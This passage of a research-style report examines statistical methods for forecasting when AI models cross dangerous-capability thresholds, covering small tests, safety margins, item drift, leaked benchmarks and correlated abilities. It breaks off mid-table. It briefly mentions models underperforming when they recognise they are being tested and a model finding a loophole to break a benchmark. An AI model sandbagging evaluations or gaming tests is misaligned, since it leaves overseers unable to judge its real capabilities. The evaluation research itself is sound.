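Even with a sound scale, the pass mark comes from a test, and tests of dangerous capabilities are often small. A single task for an AI agent can cost hundreds of dollars to run, according to *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models.

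They illustrate the problem with a pass mark of 25%, and ask whether a score of 24.9% is harmless if 25.1% is dangerous. A test with 20 tasks can't come close to making that distinction. If a model's true success rate is p, meaning the share it would solve of a very large set of similar tasks, then the chance that it solves exactly s of 20 independent tasks is

P(s) = C(20, s) · p^s · (1 − p)^(20 − s)

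where C(20, s) is the number of ways to choose s tasks from 20. The next table works backwards from the number solved to the true rate.

| Tasks solved | 95% interval for the true rate | Chance that the true rate is above 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 0% to 16% | under 1% |
| 3 of 20 | 5% to 36% | 19% |
| 5 of 20 | 11% to 47% | 57% |
| 7 of 20 | 18% to 57% | 87% |
| 10 of 20 | 30% to 70% | 99% |

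The probabilities in the last column are based on every success rate being equally likely before the test. A model that solves three tasks falls short of the pass mark, but its true success rate has about a one-in-five chance of being above that mark.

This uncertainty is large compared with the pace of progress. In the earlier cyber example, the slope is 1.5 and ability rises by 1.6 units a year, so the log-odds of success rise by 2.4 a year. At that rate, going from 11% to 47% would take nearly ten months. A forecaster can reduce uncertainty about a model's ability by using its scores on other tests, but can learn how hard the dangerous-capability test is only from results on that test.

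The usual error bars often hide the problem. The textbook formula is p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the observed score and N is the number of tasks. If a model solves none of the tasks or all of them, the error bar has zero width, as though the result were certain. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this formula on simulated data and found its intervals too narrow. Even with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the two methods used in the table, the Wilson score interval (middle column) and a simple Bayesian calculation (last column). But many evaluators use no error bars at all, which *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) still describes as the status quo.

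Running each task many times doesn't help much. When Luettgau and colleagues gave several models ten attempts at each of 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of AI assistants, the models either always succeeded or always failed on most tasks. Scores on a test made up of such tasks can stay near zero for several generations of models and then quickly approach the maximum, as they did on METR's old suite. As *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* points out, nobody can forecast scores on tests hard enough for future models if those tests don't exist yet.

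### Getting more from small tests

HiBayES is Luettgau and colleagues' statistical answer to small tests. It's a hierarchical Bayesian method, which means that it groups results into levels, such as attempts within tasks and tasks within subjects, and estimates all the levels together. A simple version for a model tested on several subjects is

solved_j ~ Binomial(n_j, p_j)

ln(p_j/(1 − p_j)) ~ Normal(μ, σ)

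Here n_j is the number of tasks in subject j, and p_j is the model's success rate on them. The average across subjects, in log-odds, is μ, and σ is how much the subjects differ. The method pulls the estimate for a subject with few tasks towards the average, and the pull is stronger when the subjects differ less. Statisticians call this partial pooling.

Suppose the other subjects suggest a success rate of 30%, and this evidence is given the same weight as ten tasks. If a model solves all four tasks in a new subject, a simplified pooled estimate is (3 + 4)/(10 + 4), or 50%, instead of 100%. If it solves 40 out of 40, the estimate is 86%, because the direct evidence now outweighs the rest.

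The method also changes what an overall score means. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got about 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. The plain average across all questions is about 78%, mostly because there were more reasoning questions. HiBayES puts the overall figure midway between the two scores, at about 66%. With a pass mark of 75%, the model would pass only on the plain average, so a developer needs to choose the calculation before seeing the results.

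Luettgau and colleagues let each task have its own success rate to account for tasks that models nearly always pass or nearly always fail, and this fitted the GAIA results better. Llewellyn and Gray address a related problem in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* by grouping similar questions, since 20 near-copies of one question provide much less evidence than 20 different ones.

These methods let a developer replace a yes-or-no verdict with a probability. The developer could, for example, add safeguards once there is a 10% chance that a model's true rate exceeds the pass mark. This also gives forecasters a better starting point. But partial pooling assumes that a model's skills are broadly similar. If a model is mediocre at most hacking tasks but exceptional at one dangerous kind, pooling will lower its score on the dangerous kind and could hide the risk. A developer should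 therefore look at the unpooled results too.

### Elicitation and help to novices

Scores also depend on how well testers elicit a model's abilities. UK AISI's *HiBayES*, a summary of the institute's work, reports that some models did better when set to reason for longer. Scores can therefore rise over time partly because testers get better at elicitation. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) warns that others may put much more effort into eliciting a model's abilities than Google puts into assessing them, so its evaluations need to be conservative. Models may also underperform when they recognise they are being tested.

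Some thresholds concern what a person can do with a model's help. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a study in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with access to a model and some without. The study's result, called uplift, is the difference between the two groups' success rates.

An uplift study has no test items whose difficulties can be reused for the next model. Its result depends on who takes part, how long they have, and what the control group is allowed to use. Small studies are also imprecise. If nine of 20 novices succeed with the model and four of 20 succeed without it, the uplift is 25 percentage points, but a 95% interval based on Wilson's method runs from −4 to 49. A second study a year later would give a forecaster two very uncertain points to estimate a trend from.

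UK AISI suggests that its method could eventually predict the results of uplift studies from automated tests. This would require several uplift studies on models also evaluated with those tests.

It can be hard to tell whether even an existing model has crossed a capability threshold. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's decision to release that model under its existing safeguards, but argued that the company's process was "breaking down" and might not reach the right answer for its next major model. A sceptic would argue that a company that struggles to judge its current model has little hope of predicting when a future one will cross a threshold.

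### Testing often and leaving a margin

Sceptics want developers to test models frequently and set an alert threshold well below the capability level of concern. When Google DeepMind (2024) announced its first safety framework, it planned "early warning evaluations" that would run often enough to give notice before a model reached a critical level. Its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* called for a safety buffer to cover the gap between rounds of testing.

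Google's current framework similarly has an "alert threshold", which is meant to flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. Google can also run lighter versions of the tests on updated models. When a model triggers an alert, the company assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response.

Developers can also treat every test result as a lower bound, as OpenAI does. Lewis would add evidence from outside the tests, which for cybersecurity might include incidents, insurance premiums and newly reported software flaws. Such evidence is closer to what people care about, but much of it arrives only after the harm has begun.

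Testing more often produces more false alarms. A model with a true success rate of 15% has a 17% chance of solving at least five of 20 tasks, which would meet a 25% pass mark. Over four rounds with fresh tasks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 53%. Sceptics can accept this if an alarm leads only to a closer look, but false alarms would be expensive if each one stopped a release.

### How late a warning might come

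Frequent tests can still miss a crossing. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a theoretical model of how this happens. It places all dangers on a single scale of severity. AI systems move up this scale over time, and evaluators have tests at various points along it. The estimated danger is the highest level at which any test has detected a dangerous ability. The model assumes there are no false alarms, so this estimate is never too high and is usually too low.

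The quality of the tests at each level is a detection rate, r. If the threshold is y* and the AI system has reached a higher level y, the chance that nobody has noticed the crossing is

P(unnoticed) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to y.

With a constant detection rate of 2 per unit of danger, a crossing has a 37% chance of still being unnoticed when the system is half a unit past the threshold. With a rate of 0.5, the chance is 78%.

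Bova and colleagues compared strong tests with tests only a quarter as sensitive. In the first two cases below, they put the threshold halfway up a ten-unit scale and varied the point where good testing stopped. In the third, they raised the threshold above the point where good testing stopped. The delays in the table are in time steps, with danger rising by one unit per step. They cover only instances in which someone eventually notices.

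| Where good testing stops | Strong tests: chance of missing the crossing; average delay | Weak tests: chance of missing the crossing; average delay |
|---|---|---|
| At the top of the scale | almost 0; 0.5 | just under 10%; 1.5 |
| One unit past the threshold | about 10%; just under 0.5 | about 40%; 1.3 |
| Before the threshold | over 80%; about 1 | over 80%; about 1 |

In the theoretical model, evaluators can confirm a crossing only with tests at or above the threshold, so they need to build tests harder than the threshold before any AI system can pass them. If they test thoroughly only up to the threshold, they will probably miss the crossing. The average detection delay can also be misleading. For weak tests, it falls from 1.5 to 1.3 steps when good testing stops earlier, because many late detections become misses, which the average leaves out.

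Evaluators who test only at the threshold face a different problem. They don't see danger rising towards it, and may have no safeguards ready when a test shows that a model has crossed it. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing a limited budget between tests near the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers.

The numbers are illustrative, because Bova and colleagues did not estimate detection rates for any real set of tests, and they say doing so is challenging. Their theoretical model also assumes that dangers lie on a single scale, so critics who reject an "AI IQ" can't fully rely on it.

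### The forecast inside a safety margin

Forecasters can reply that these alternatives already contain a forecast. Bova and colleagues measure delay in units of AI progress, so a developer needs to know the rate of progress to convert the delay into months. They also note that if people could forecast danger accurately, the best strategy would be to put all testing resources at and just below the predicted level.

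The size of a safety margin depends on the same rate. Suppose a developer wants to be warned before any model reaches the pass mark p*, and it tests every T years. If a is the test's slope and g is the yearly growth in ability, the alarm should go off at a score of

σ(ln(p*/(1 − p*)) − a·g·T).

The table uses a pass mark of 50%, a slope of 1.5 and growth of 1.6 units a year, as in the cyber example, and then doubles the growth rate.

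| Time between tests | Alarm score at normal growth | Alarm score if growth doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 35% | 23% |
| 6 months | 23% | 8% |
| 12 months | 8% | 1% |

A developer that sets its alarm at 35% and tests every three months implicitly assumes that ability won't grow much faster than 1.6 units a year. If it also needs three months to install safeguards, it should use the six-month row. With yearly tests, the margin becomes impractical because a 20-task test can't distinguish a true rate of 8% from one of 1% with any confidence.

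Google's framework accounts for this dependence by allowing the company to test more often or move its alert thresholds when models improve so quickly that the buffer becomes too small. The longest acceptable interval also depends on the rate of improvement. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) says that one report's month-long gap between the last events it covered and its publication would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed long.

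The forecasters are right that every margin assumes a rate of progress, but sceptics need to predict that rate only until the next test. If growth is 25% slower or faster than expected, a crossing predicted three months ahead will come at most a month late. A crossing predicted two years ahead could come eight months late or nearly five months early. Frequent tests also let a developer correct its estimate of the rate before the error becomes large.

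Frequent testing with a wide margin is therefore the safer choice for safeguards that take a few weeks to install. But a developer can't use it to decide when to start on safeguards that take a year or more to build, or to produce the timeline estimates that the EU's Code of Practice requires. For both, the developer needs a longer-range forecast, even a rough one.

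## Do test items stay equally hard for newer models?

Forecasters estimate a test's difficulty from the results of existing models, then assume the test will be equally hard for future ones. The ECI relies on this assumption, as do Truong and colleagues' Item Response Scaling Laws, which need items calibrated in advance. METR's time horizons rely on it less, because they measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans. If newer models find the old tests easier for some reason other than greater ability, the estimated trend in ability will be too steep and the forecast dates too early.

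### Invariance and drift in educational testing

Exam boards have the same problem when they compare pupils who sat a test in different years or languages. *Differential Item Functioning* (Wallin and Huang, 2026) reviews how psychometricians deal with it. Measurement invariance means that test-takers of equal ability have the same chance of success on an item, whichever group they belong to. An item that breaks this condition shows differential item functioning (DIF). When the groups took the test at different times, psychometricians usually call this item parameter drift. Difficulty drift is a change in the difficulty parameter, b.

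To detect differential item functioning (DIF), an analyst has to compare models of equal ability. A higher score for one group isn't enough, because if models from 2026 solve 80% of a test and models from 2024 solve 40%, the newer ones may just be better. For example, if an item had a difficulty of 1 for the 2024 models, a 2024 model with ability θ = 1 solved it half the time. If a small 2026 model with the same ability solves it 73% of the time, the item's difficulty for the newer generation is 0.

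### Comparing two generations of models

To test for drift, an analyst estimates the item difficulties twice, once from the earlier models' results and once from the later models' results. The two sets of estimates aren't comparable yet, because each fit has its own zero, often set at the average ability of the models in that fit. The later models are stronger, so setting the zero this way makes every item look easier in their fit.

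The two sets of difficulty estimates are linked by anchor items, which both groups attempted and whose difficulty the analyst assumes hasn't changed. The analyst calculates the average change in the anchors' estimates from the first set to the second, subtracts it from every estimate in the second set, and then compares the remaining items one at a time. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Item | Difficulty, earlier models | Difficulty, later models | After linking (+2.0) | Drift |
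|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor 1 | 0.0 | −2.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Anchor 2 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Anchor 3 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.1 | +0.1 |
| Public coding task | 1.5 | −1.4 | 0.6 | −0.9 |
| Private coding task | 2.5 | 0.6 | 2.6 | +0.1 |

The link of 2.0 is also the estimated gain in ability from the earlier models to the later ones. The public coding task became 0.9 units easier than that gain explains, so a model that should solve it 50% of the time now solves it 71% of the time. If slopes can also change, the anchors have to set the scale's unit as well as its zero.

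Old AI models can take new tests, which is a big advantage over school exams, where pupils from 2024 can't go back and sit the 2026 paper. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) links sets of items through the models that attempted all of them, and notes that with people it is rarely feasible for everyone to answer every item. The advantage lasts only as long as someone keeps the old models running.

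### What no analysis of scores can detect

Analysts can detect drift in an item's difficulty only relative to other items. Suppose every item became one unit easier for newer models. In the one-parameter model, the chance of success depends only on ability minus difficulty, θ − b, so lowering every b by one changes those models' scores exactly as raising each of their θs by one would. Nobody could tell from the answers which had happened. Wallin and Huang show that this also holds when items have different slopes.

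Using anchors avoids the problem by assuming that those items are equally hard for both groups, but the model's fit can't show whether that assumption is wrong. Wallin and Huang give an example with five items. Three are equally hard for both groups, while the fourth is 0.6 units easier for the second group and the fifth is 0.8 units easier. An analyst who uses the fifth item as the only anchor will overestimate the second group's ability by 0.8 units. For that group, the three stable items will seem 0.8 units harder, and the fourth will seem 0.2 units harder when it is actually easier. The predicted scores will be identical to those from the correct analysis. If ability rises by 1.6 units a year, as in the earlier cyber example, the 0.8-unit error equals six months of progress.

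An analyst with no trusted anchors can assume that most items are stable and choose the link that makes the total drift as small as possible. In effect, this treats the median item as unchanged. It gives the right answer in the five-item example, but it would fail if three of the five items had drifted. It is quite possible that most items have drifted in public benchmarks that have been online for years. Wallin and Huang list widespread DIF without known anchors among the field's open problems.

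A forecast of when models will reach the pass mark would still be right if every item, including those in the dangerous-capability evaluation, became easier at the same rate, though passing would then be weaker evidence of danger. The forecast goes wrong when the items used to estimate the trend become easier or harder relative to those in the evaluation.

### How drift moves a crossing date

Suppose a general index rises by g points a year, and the best model is Δ points short of the pass mark on the threshold test. The items behind the index become easier by d₁ points a year, and those in the threshold test by d₂. The time to the crossing is

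t = Δ/(g − d₁ + d₂).

A forecaster who ignores drift calculates Δ/g. The table uses a gap of 20 points and growth of 15 points a year.

| Items that become easier by 5 points a year | Forecast | Actual crossing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 months | 16 months |
| Items behind the index | 16 months | 24 months |
| Both sets | 16 months | 16 months |
| Threshold test only | 16 months | 12 months |

In the second row, a third of the apparent progress is drift, and the developer prepares eight months too soon. The last row is more dangerous because the developer has four months less to prepare than it planned. This could happen if a company trained its models heavily on hacking exercises while the general index remained accurate.

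Drift can also happen suddenly, for instance when the answers to a popular test leak. If the anchors become 5 points easier, later models' ability estimates will be 5 points too high, and the gap to the threshold will look 5 points smaller than it is. If ability grows 15 points a year, the forecast will be four months early.

The table uses 20 points as the true gap today, which is reasonable if the developer has just run the threshold test on its best model. If the developer instead calibrated the test two years ago and has relied on the index since, 5 points of drift a year means that the index now overstates ability by 10 points. The true gap is then 30 points, and the crossing is 36 months away. Developers can avoid most of this error by running the threshold test on every new model, as long as some models score well above zero.

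### Leaked answers and practice

The best-documented case of leakage is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs in open-source Python software. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it. The company had GPT-5 spend up to 15 turns per task trying to draw memorised details out of three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original programmer's fix or the exact wording of the problem. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's ID.

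Memorised details can help a model pass a task it would otherwise fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the task never clearly asked for, and the model recalled in its written reasoning which version of the software had introduced it. Those 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, while the best published score had risen by 6 percentage points in the previous six months. Earlier models may have solved some of the same tasks, so leakage doesn't necessarily explain the whole rise, but an effect of that size could easily account for a large part of it.

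Testers can measure leakage by writing fresh items in the same style as the originals and giving both sets to old and new models. These scores are made up to show the calculation.

| | Old items | Fresh items | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 40% | 38% | 0.08 |
| Newer model | 80% | 70% | 0.54 |

The fresh items are slightly harder for the older model and much harder for the newer one. The old items have therefore become about 0.46 units easier relative to the fresh ones. The newer model gains 1.79 units on the old items and 1.34 on the fresh ones, so about a quarter of its apparent progress is drift.

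Evidence from newer tests is fairly encouraging. OpenAI ran its memorisation check on SWE-bench Pro, the test it now recommends, and found fewer and milder cases, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. Two earlier results are also encouraging: Truong and colleagues' ability estimates carried over from one year's AIME problems to the next, and Ho and colleagues found no clear inflation on the benchmarks that developers report. Leakage can ruin a single public test, but it probably affects an index that combines dozens of tests much less.

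Fresh items don't reveal every kind of preparation. A developer can train a model on tasks that resemble a benchmark without using its answers, and the model will then do better on fresh items of that kind too. To detect this, an analyst has to compare the model's scores on the benchmark with its scores on items of a different kind.

### Reinforcement learning, tools and larger budgets

RL is a likely cause of such uneven gains. It works best where a computer can check the answer, so it should make programming and mathematics items easier relative to items that call for judgement or practical laboratory knowledge. METR's results from November 2026 fit this pattern, but they compare whole tasks. The strongest evidence would come from comparing item difficulties for reasoning models with those for earlier models.

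The effect on a forecast depends on the threshold. A computer can check capture-the-flag exercises, so they have probably become easier for newer models, along with the coding tests that supply much of the general trend. A forecast from that trend may therefore give about the right date for a cybersecurity threshold, or even one that is too late. For a biology threshold, the forecast date is more likely to be too early, because advice to a novice in a laboratory is much harder to check.

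Test set-ups change too. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that in checks by Epoch AI, changing the agent software (the program that lets a model use tools and work through a task) moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 percentage points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, one model scored from 74% to 80% depending on the settings. Popular testing libraries use different prompt wording and different temperatures, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1 per index point, a rise from 74% to 80% looks like a gain of 3.4 points, or nearly three months of progress.

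If better tools or longer reasoning help equally on every item, the model and its tools are more capable together, and a forecaster should count the gain rather than treat it as drift. Drift occurs when they help more on some items than on others. For example, a web browser makes questions about obscure facts easy but does little for a mathematical proof, so an index with many factual questions would jump when testers first allowed browsing.

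A model can also find a way around the task. In the October 2026 issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Elliot Stewart reports that GPT-6 Astra discovered "a creative way to break" Epoch AI's board game benchmark. An item with such a loophole suddenly becomes easy for any model that can find it, even if the model can't play the game.

### Faulty items and new versions

An item with a wrong answer key can look extremely hard because even the best models "fail" it. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. The most common fault was a test that accepted only one way of writing the fix, followed by a test for features that the task description didn't mention.

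That comes to 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved everything else would score about 84%. Above that, a model improves its score mainly by guessing or remembering what the hidden tests require, so leaked answers help most on the faulty items. Even if nothing had leaked, a forecaster who extends an S-curve towards 100% would misread progress near the top of this test.

Correcting faulty problems can itself make scores jump. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), the update of 12 June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Bogaart and colleagues report that scores rose across the board and that the ranking of models stayed similar. Joining the old scores to the new ones would therefore show a false burst of progress in June. Forecasters can avoid this by treating the corrected version as a new test and linking it to the old one through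 models scored on both.

Faulty items can also affect rankings. Truong, Goodman and colleagues (2026) say in *A Measurement Science Roadmap* that about 8.8% of the items in GSM8K, the school mathematics test, contain errors. In one case the grading accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00". With the faulty items removed, their chart shows DeepSeek-R1 rising from ninth to second among 11 models, and its score rising from 80.9% to 94.6%. But removing 8.8% of the items could raise a score of 80.9% to 88.7% at most, so something else must have changed, perhaps the grading. The example shows that faulty items matter, but it is a poor guide to the size of their effect.

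A new version of a test suite can also stretch the scale. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared the time horizons of seven models on METR's original suite and on the larger one from January 2026. For each doubling on the old suite, the time horizon rose by about 1.2 doublings on the new one (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39). A doubling time of seven months on the old suite would therefore become 5.8 months on the new one, with no change in the models. This may explain some of the fall in METR's published doubling time.

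Seven models are too few to be sure. Costa calculates that a comparison of that size would reliably detect only a stretch of about 25%, and that detecting one of 10% would take around 31 models. The larger comparison would be worth doing because 52 of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's audit of public forecasting evidence came from METR, so a change in METR's scale affects most of the evidence forecasters have.

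### Real drift and estimation error

An item's estimated difficulty can change even if the item itself hasn't. This problem is worst for new, very hard tests. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues explain in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) that when nearly every model fails an item, its estimated difficulty tends towards infinity. Once stronger models start to solve it, the estimate falls and the item seems to have become easier. In the earlier example of a hard new test, a small change in one model's score moved the estimated difficulty by 9 points, more than the 5 points of drift in the calculations above.

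Slopes are even less reliable. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested 192 models on eight safety benchmarks, split the models at random into two halves, and fitted each half separately. They then took the 25 items with the steepest slopes in one half and compared them with the same items in the other. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the slopes in the other half were on average only 28% as steep. Adding priors that discourage extreme values raised this to 68%. Both halves came from the same pool of models, so drift between generations caused none of the difference.

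Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, simulated answers using item parameters and ability distributions from six language-model benchmarks, so that they could check estimates against known true values. Across 18,000 conditions, they compared four ways of fitting item response models: marginal maximum likelihood, Markov chain Monte Carlo, variational inference and a neural network. The first two are the classical methods, and they can be too slow for large benchmarks. Methods that scale to large benchmarks can give unreliable item estimates and rankings when there are few models or when abilities don't follow a normal distribution.

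A drift test that splits models into two groups by release date leaves fewer models in each group, and models released around the same time often have similar abilities. Fitting the two groups separately will therefore produce different item estimates even if every item is stable.

Drift in an item's difficulty is hard to detect with few models. With 40 models in each group, a slope of 1 and abilities close to the item's difficulty, each difficulty estimate has a standard error of roughly 0.32 units. The difference between the two groups' estimates has a standard error of 0.45, so the estimated difficulty has to change by nearly 0.9 units to be statistically significant at the 5% level. On a test of 400 stable items, about 20 would still show a significant change by chance.

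Testing groups of similar items for drift is therefore better than testing single items. The average drift of 50 similar items has a standard error of only about 0.06 if their errors are independent. The actual standard error is higher because models from the same developer tend to share data and training methods, and so make many of the same mistakes.

Simulations that show IRT working well often don't test whether items stay equally hard for newer models. In *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, Kang (2026) found that IRT recovered the correct ranking of systems almost perfectly, even with up to 70% of the results missing. But each simulated item was equally hard for every system of the same ability, so the simulations could not show how IRT performs when an item's difficulty changes for newer models.

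### What tests of real items have found

The most thorough recent example of such a test compares languages instead of model generations. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) gave about 100 models the same 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages and the same 400 general-knowledge questions in seven. They estimated item difficulties separately for each language and used the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking varied least across languages as anchors. They then tested whether each remaining item was harder or easier in the other languages than in English, with a correction to keep the expected share of false alarms at 5%.

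On average, 48% of the mathematics problems tested and 32% of the general-knowledge questions shifted in difficulty. The most stable quarter of items served as anchors and was not tested, so the share of all mathematics problems that shifted is probably closer to 36%. Swahili had the highest rate for general knowledge, at 69%. The average shift was 1.14 units for mathematics and 1.50 for general knowledge. Across both tests, these shifts changed the chance of success by about 22 percentage points for a model whose ability matched the item's difficulty.

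Model rankings changed little. Dhar and colleagues chose half of the mathematics problems using difficulties from one language. In another language, scores on that half ranked models almost exactly as the full test did, with a rank correlation of 0.95. The FrontierMath corrections also changed scores much more than rankings. A forecaster therefore can't take stable rankings as evidence that items are stable, which matters because the predicted crossing date depends on the scores.

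The percentages don't carry over to comparisons between generations of models, because translation changes an item's wording, whereas old and new models usually see the same text. All of the models tested had fewer than 20 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models have. Dhar and colleagues tested only for drift in difficulty, because slopes varied so much between languages that they could find no stable anchors for the slopes.

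On safety tests, the closest comparison is between developers. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models that had similar overall refusal scores on HarmBench, which measures whether models refuse harmful requests. They also simulated 5,000 sets of answers in which the developer had no effect, to learn how many differences chance would produce, which is a good precaution for any drift test.

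Stewart and colleagues found 13 of 398 items on which the two developers' models differed. When they scored direct requests, requests embedded in a longer text, and copyright requests separately, only one remained. Much of the apparent DIF may therefore have come from measuring three different tendencies on one scale. They caution that the separate scores could also have absorbed real differences between developers. With groups this small, the test would have detected only large effects.

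These forecasts centrally assume that test items stay equally hard across generations of models, but nobody appears to have published a direct test of this for dangerous-capability items, where it matters most. HarmBench measures models' willingness to help rather than their ability, and Stewart and colleagues did not compare old models with new ones.

Outsiders can't easily test for drift, because they need each model's result on each item and developers mostly publish totals. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing item-level results. Releasing biology and cyberattack questions could help an attacker or leak the answers, but a developer could publish results under anonymous item numbers. It could also run the drift test privately on its past evaluations.

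### Remedies

Keeping anchor items secret is the most direct way to deal with leakage. Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, recommends holding a set of anchor items constant so that analysts can compare abilities over time. These items are more likely to stay equally hard if they are private. However, a developer that sees many scores on a hidden test can gradually tune its models to it. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Design*, a textbook chapter on building evaluations, covers methods for reusing hidden tests safely. One of them, the Ladder algorithm, reports a new best score only if it beats the previous best by a clear margin.

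Anchors also stop separating models as the models improve. If the best models gain 15 index points a year, their scores rise from 10% to 90% in about three years on a test with a slope of 0.1, and in about 17 months on one with a slope of 0.21. Testers therefore need to add new anchors while the old ones still separate models. Even if the anchors are kept secret, developers can still use RL to train models on similar tasks, so the anchors should include several kinds of item, some of them similar to those in the threshold test.

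Another approach is to let difficulty change in the statistical model:

b(t) = b₀ + δ·t

Here δ is an item's yearly drift, and the analyst assumes it averages zero over the anchors. Priors that pull δ towards zero keep the estimates from fitting noise. This method can reveal that public coding items are becoming easier relative to private ones, but it can't detect drift that all the anchors share. A forecaster can allow for shared drift by reporting a range. If drift could account for 0 to 5 of the 15 points gained each year, a 20-point gap takes 16 to 24 months to close.

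Recalibration means running newer and older models on the current items and estimating the difficulties again. It's the best way to correct a new test's difficulty estimate that was too high because nearly every model failed. It helps less with real drift, where an item's difficulty has changed, because a fit with one difficulty per item gives a value between the old and the new. Analysts can check for drift by comparing actual scores with predicted ones. If older models do worse than predicted on an item and newer ones do better, the item has probably become easier.

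Keeping elicitation fixed prevents changes in tools and budgets from being mistaken for changes in the model. Costa cites the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, which has combined item response modelling with fixed agent software and controlled token budgets. But an attacker will use the best tools available, so a model tested only with 2024 tools may look much less dangerous than it is. Developers can run both set-ups, using the fixed one to estimate the trend and the one with the best available tools to judge how far the model is from the threshold.

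Dropping items that drift is the simplest remedy, but also the easiest to misuse. Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, studied 42,180 items from American school tests and found that many of the words associated with DIF belonged to minor topics that the test was meant to cover. Similarly, virology questions might become easier relative to the rest of a biology test because models had learned virology. Dropping them would discard the evidence most relevant to the threshold. Dropping only the items that became easier would also make progress look slower than it was. Experts should first look for a flaw, such as a leaked answer or a faulty key, and remove the item only if they find one.

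## Does one capability score predict dangerous capabilities?

To predict from a general trend when models will cross a dangerous-capability threshold, forecasters need stable items and a general score that rises together with the dangerous skill. They can't infer that relationship for cybersecurity from the ECI alone, because it includes almost no cyber benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*.

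Some forecasters expect dangerous capabilities to rise with a model's overall capability score, because models that do well on one test tend to do well on nearly all of them. Others reply that developers can choose to train one skill, such as hacking, well beyond the rest. The evidence mostly supports the first view for general-purpose models and the second for specialised ones.

### The common factor

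Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks, with each pair sharing at least five models. The median rank correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 means that both rank the models in the same order. It was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same type, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different types. A coding test therefore predicts the ranking on a mathematics test almost as well as the ranking on another coding test. This gives some support for applying a general trend to a skill that the index leaves out.

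Ilić and Gignac found a similar pattern in 2024 using methods from research on human intelligence, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). They looked for the separate factors that psychologists use to describe people, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but instead found one narrower factor and a general factor that affected every benchmark. The average loading on the general factor, meaning a benchmark's correlation with it, was 0.81. The general factor explained 65.6% of the variation in scores.

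The correlation between general ability and a specific capability depends on how widely the models vary, so a high correlation does not guarantee a precise forecast of crossing dates. Suppose a model's cyber ability is its general ability plus a specialised part with a standard deviation of 5 index points. Among models from many years, whose general ability has a standard deviation of 20 points, the correlation between cyber and general ability is 0.97. Among models from the same few months, with a standard deviation of 4 points, it is only about 0.6. Epoch AI cautions that, for this reason, benchmarks covering a wide range of release dates tend to show higher correlations. The typical error in a crossing date is the same for both groups, about four months if ability rises by 15 points a year.

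### Training for one skill

Specialised training can raise a model's score on one test without raising its scores even on closely related ones. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) examines models that developers had trained further for a popular coding benchmark. The gains almost never carried over to other coding tasks. Two of these models, SWE-agent-LM-7B and OpenHands-LM-32B, did worse on several benchmarks than the models they started from, partly because they no longer followed instructions. Stronger foundation models, by contrast, usually did better on most tasks.

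Epoch AI warns that a specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its field. Someone could train a mediocre open-weight model intensively for hacking, and a forecaster who watched only general scores would have no warning.

### A model with several abilities

Multidimensional item response theory gives each AI model several abilities, and gives each test a weight for every ability. With two abilities, the chance of success is

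p = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d)

where a₁ and a₂ are the weights and d is the level that the weighted sum must reach for a 50% chance. With only one ability, this is the ordinary two-parameter model, and d equals slope times difficulty.

Let θ₁ be reasoning and θ₂ be skill with software tools. A general index of mostly written questions might weight them 0.8 and 0.2. A cyber test might weight them 0.5 and 1, with d = 3. The three models below have the same general score, and the last column assumes that both abilities rise by 1.6 units a year.

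| Model | Reasoning | Tool skill | General score | Cyber test | Months to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
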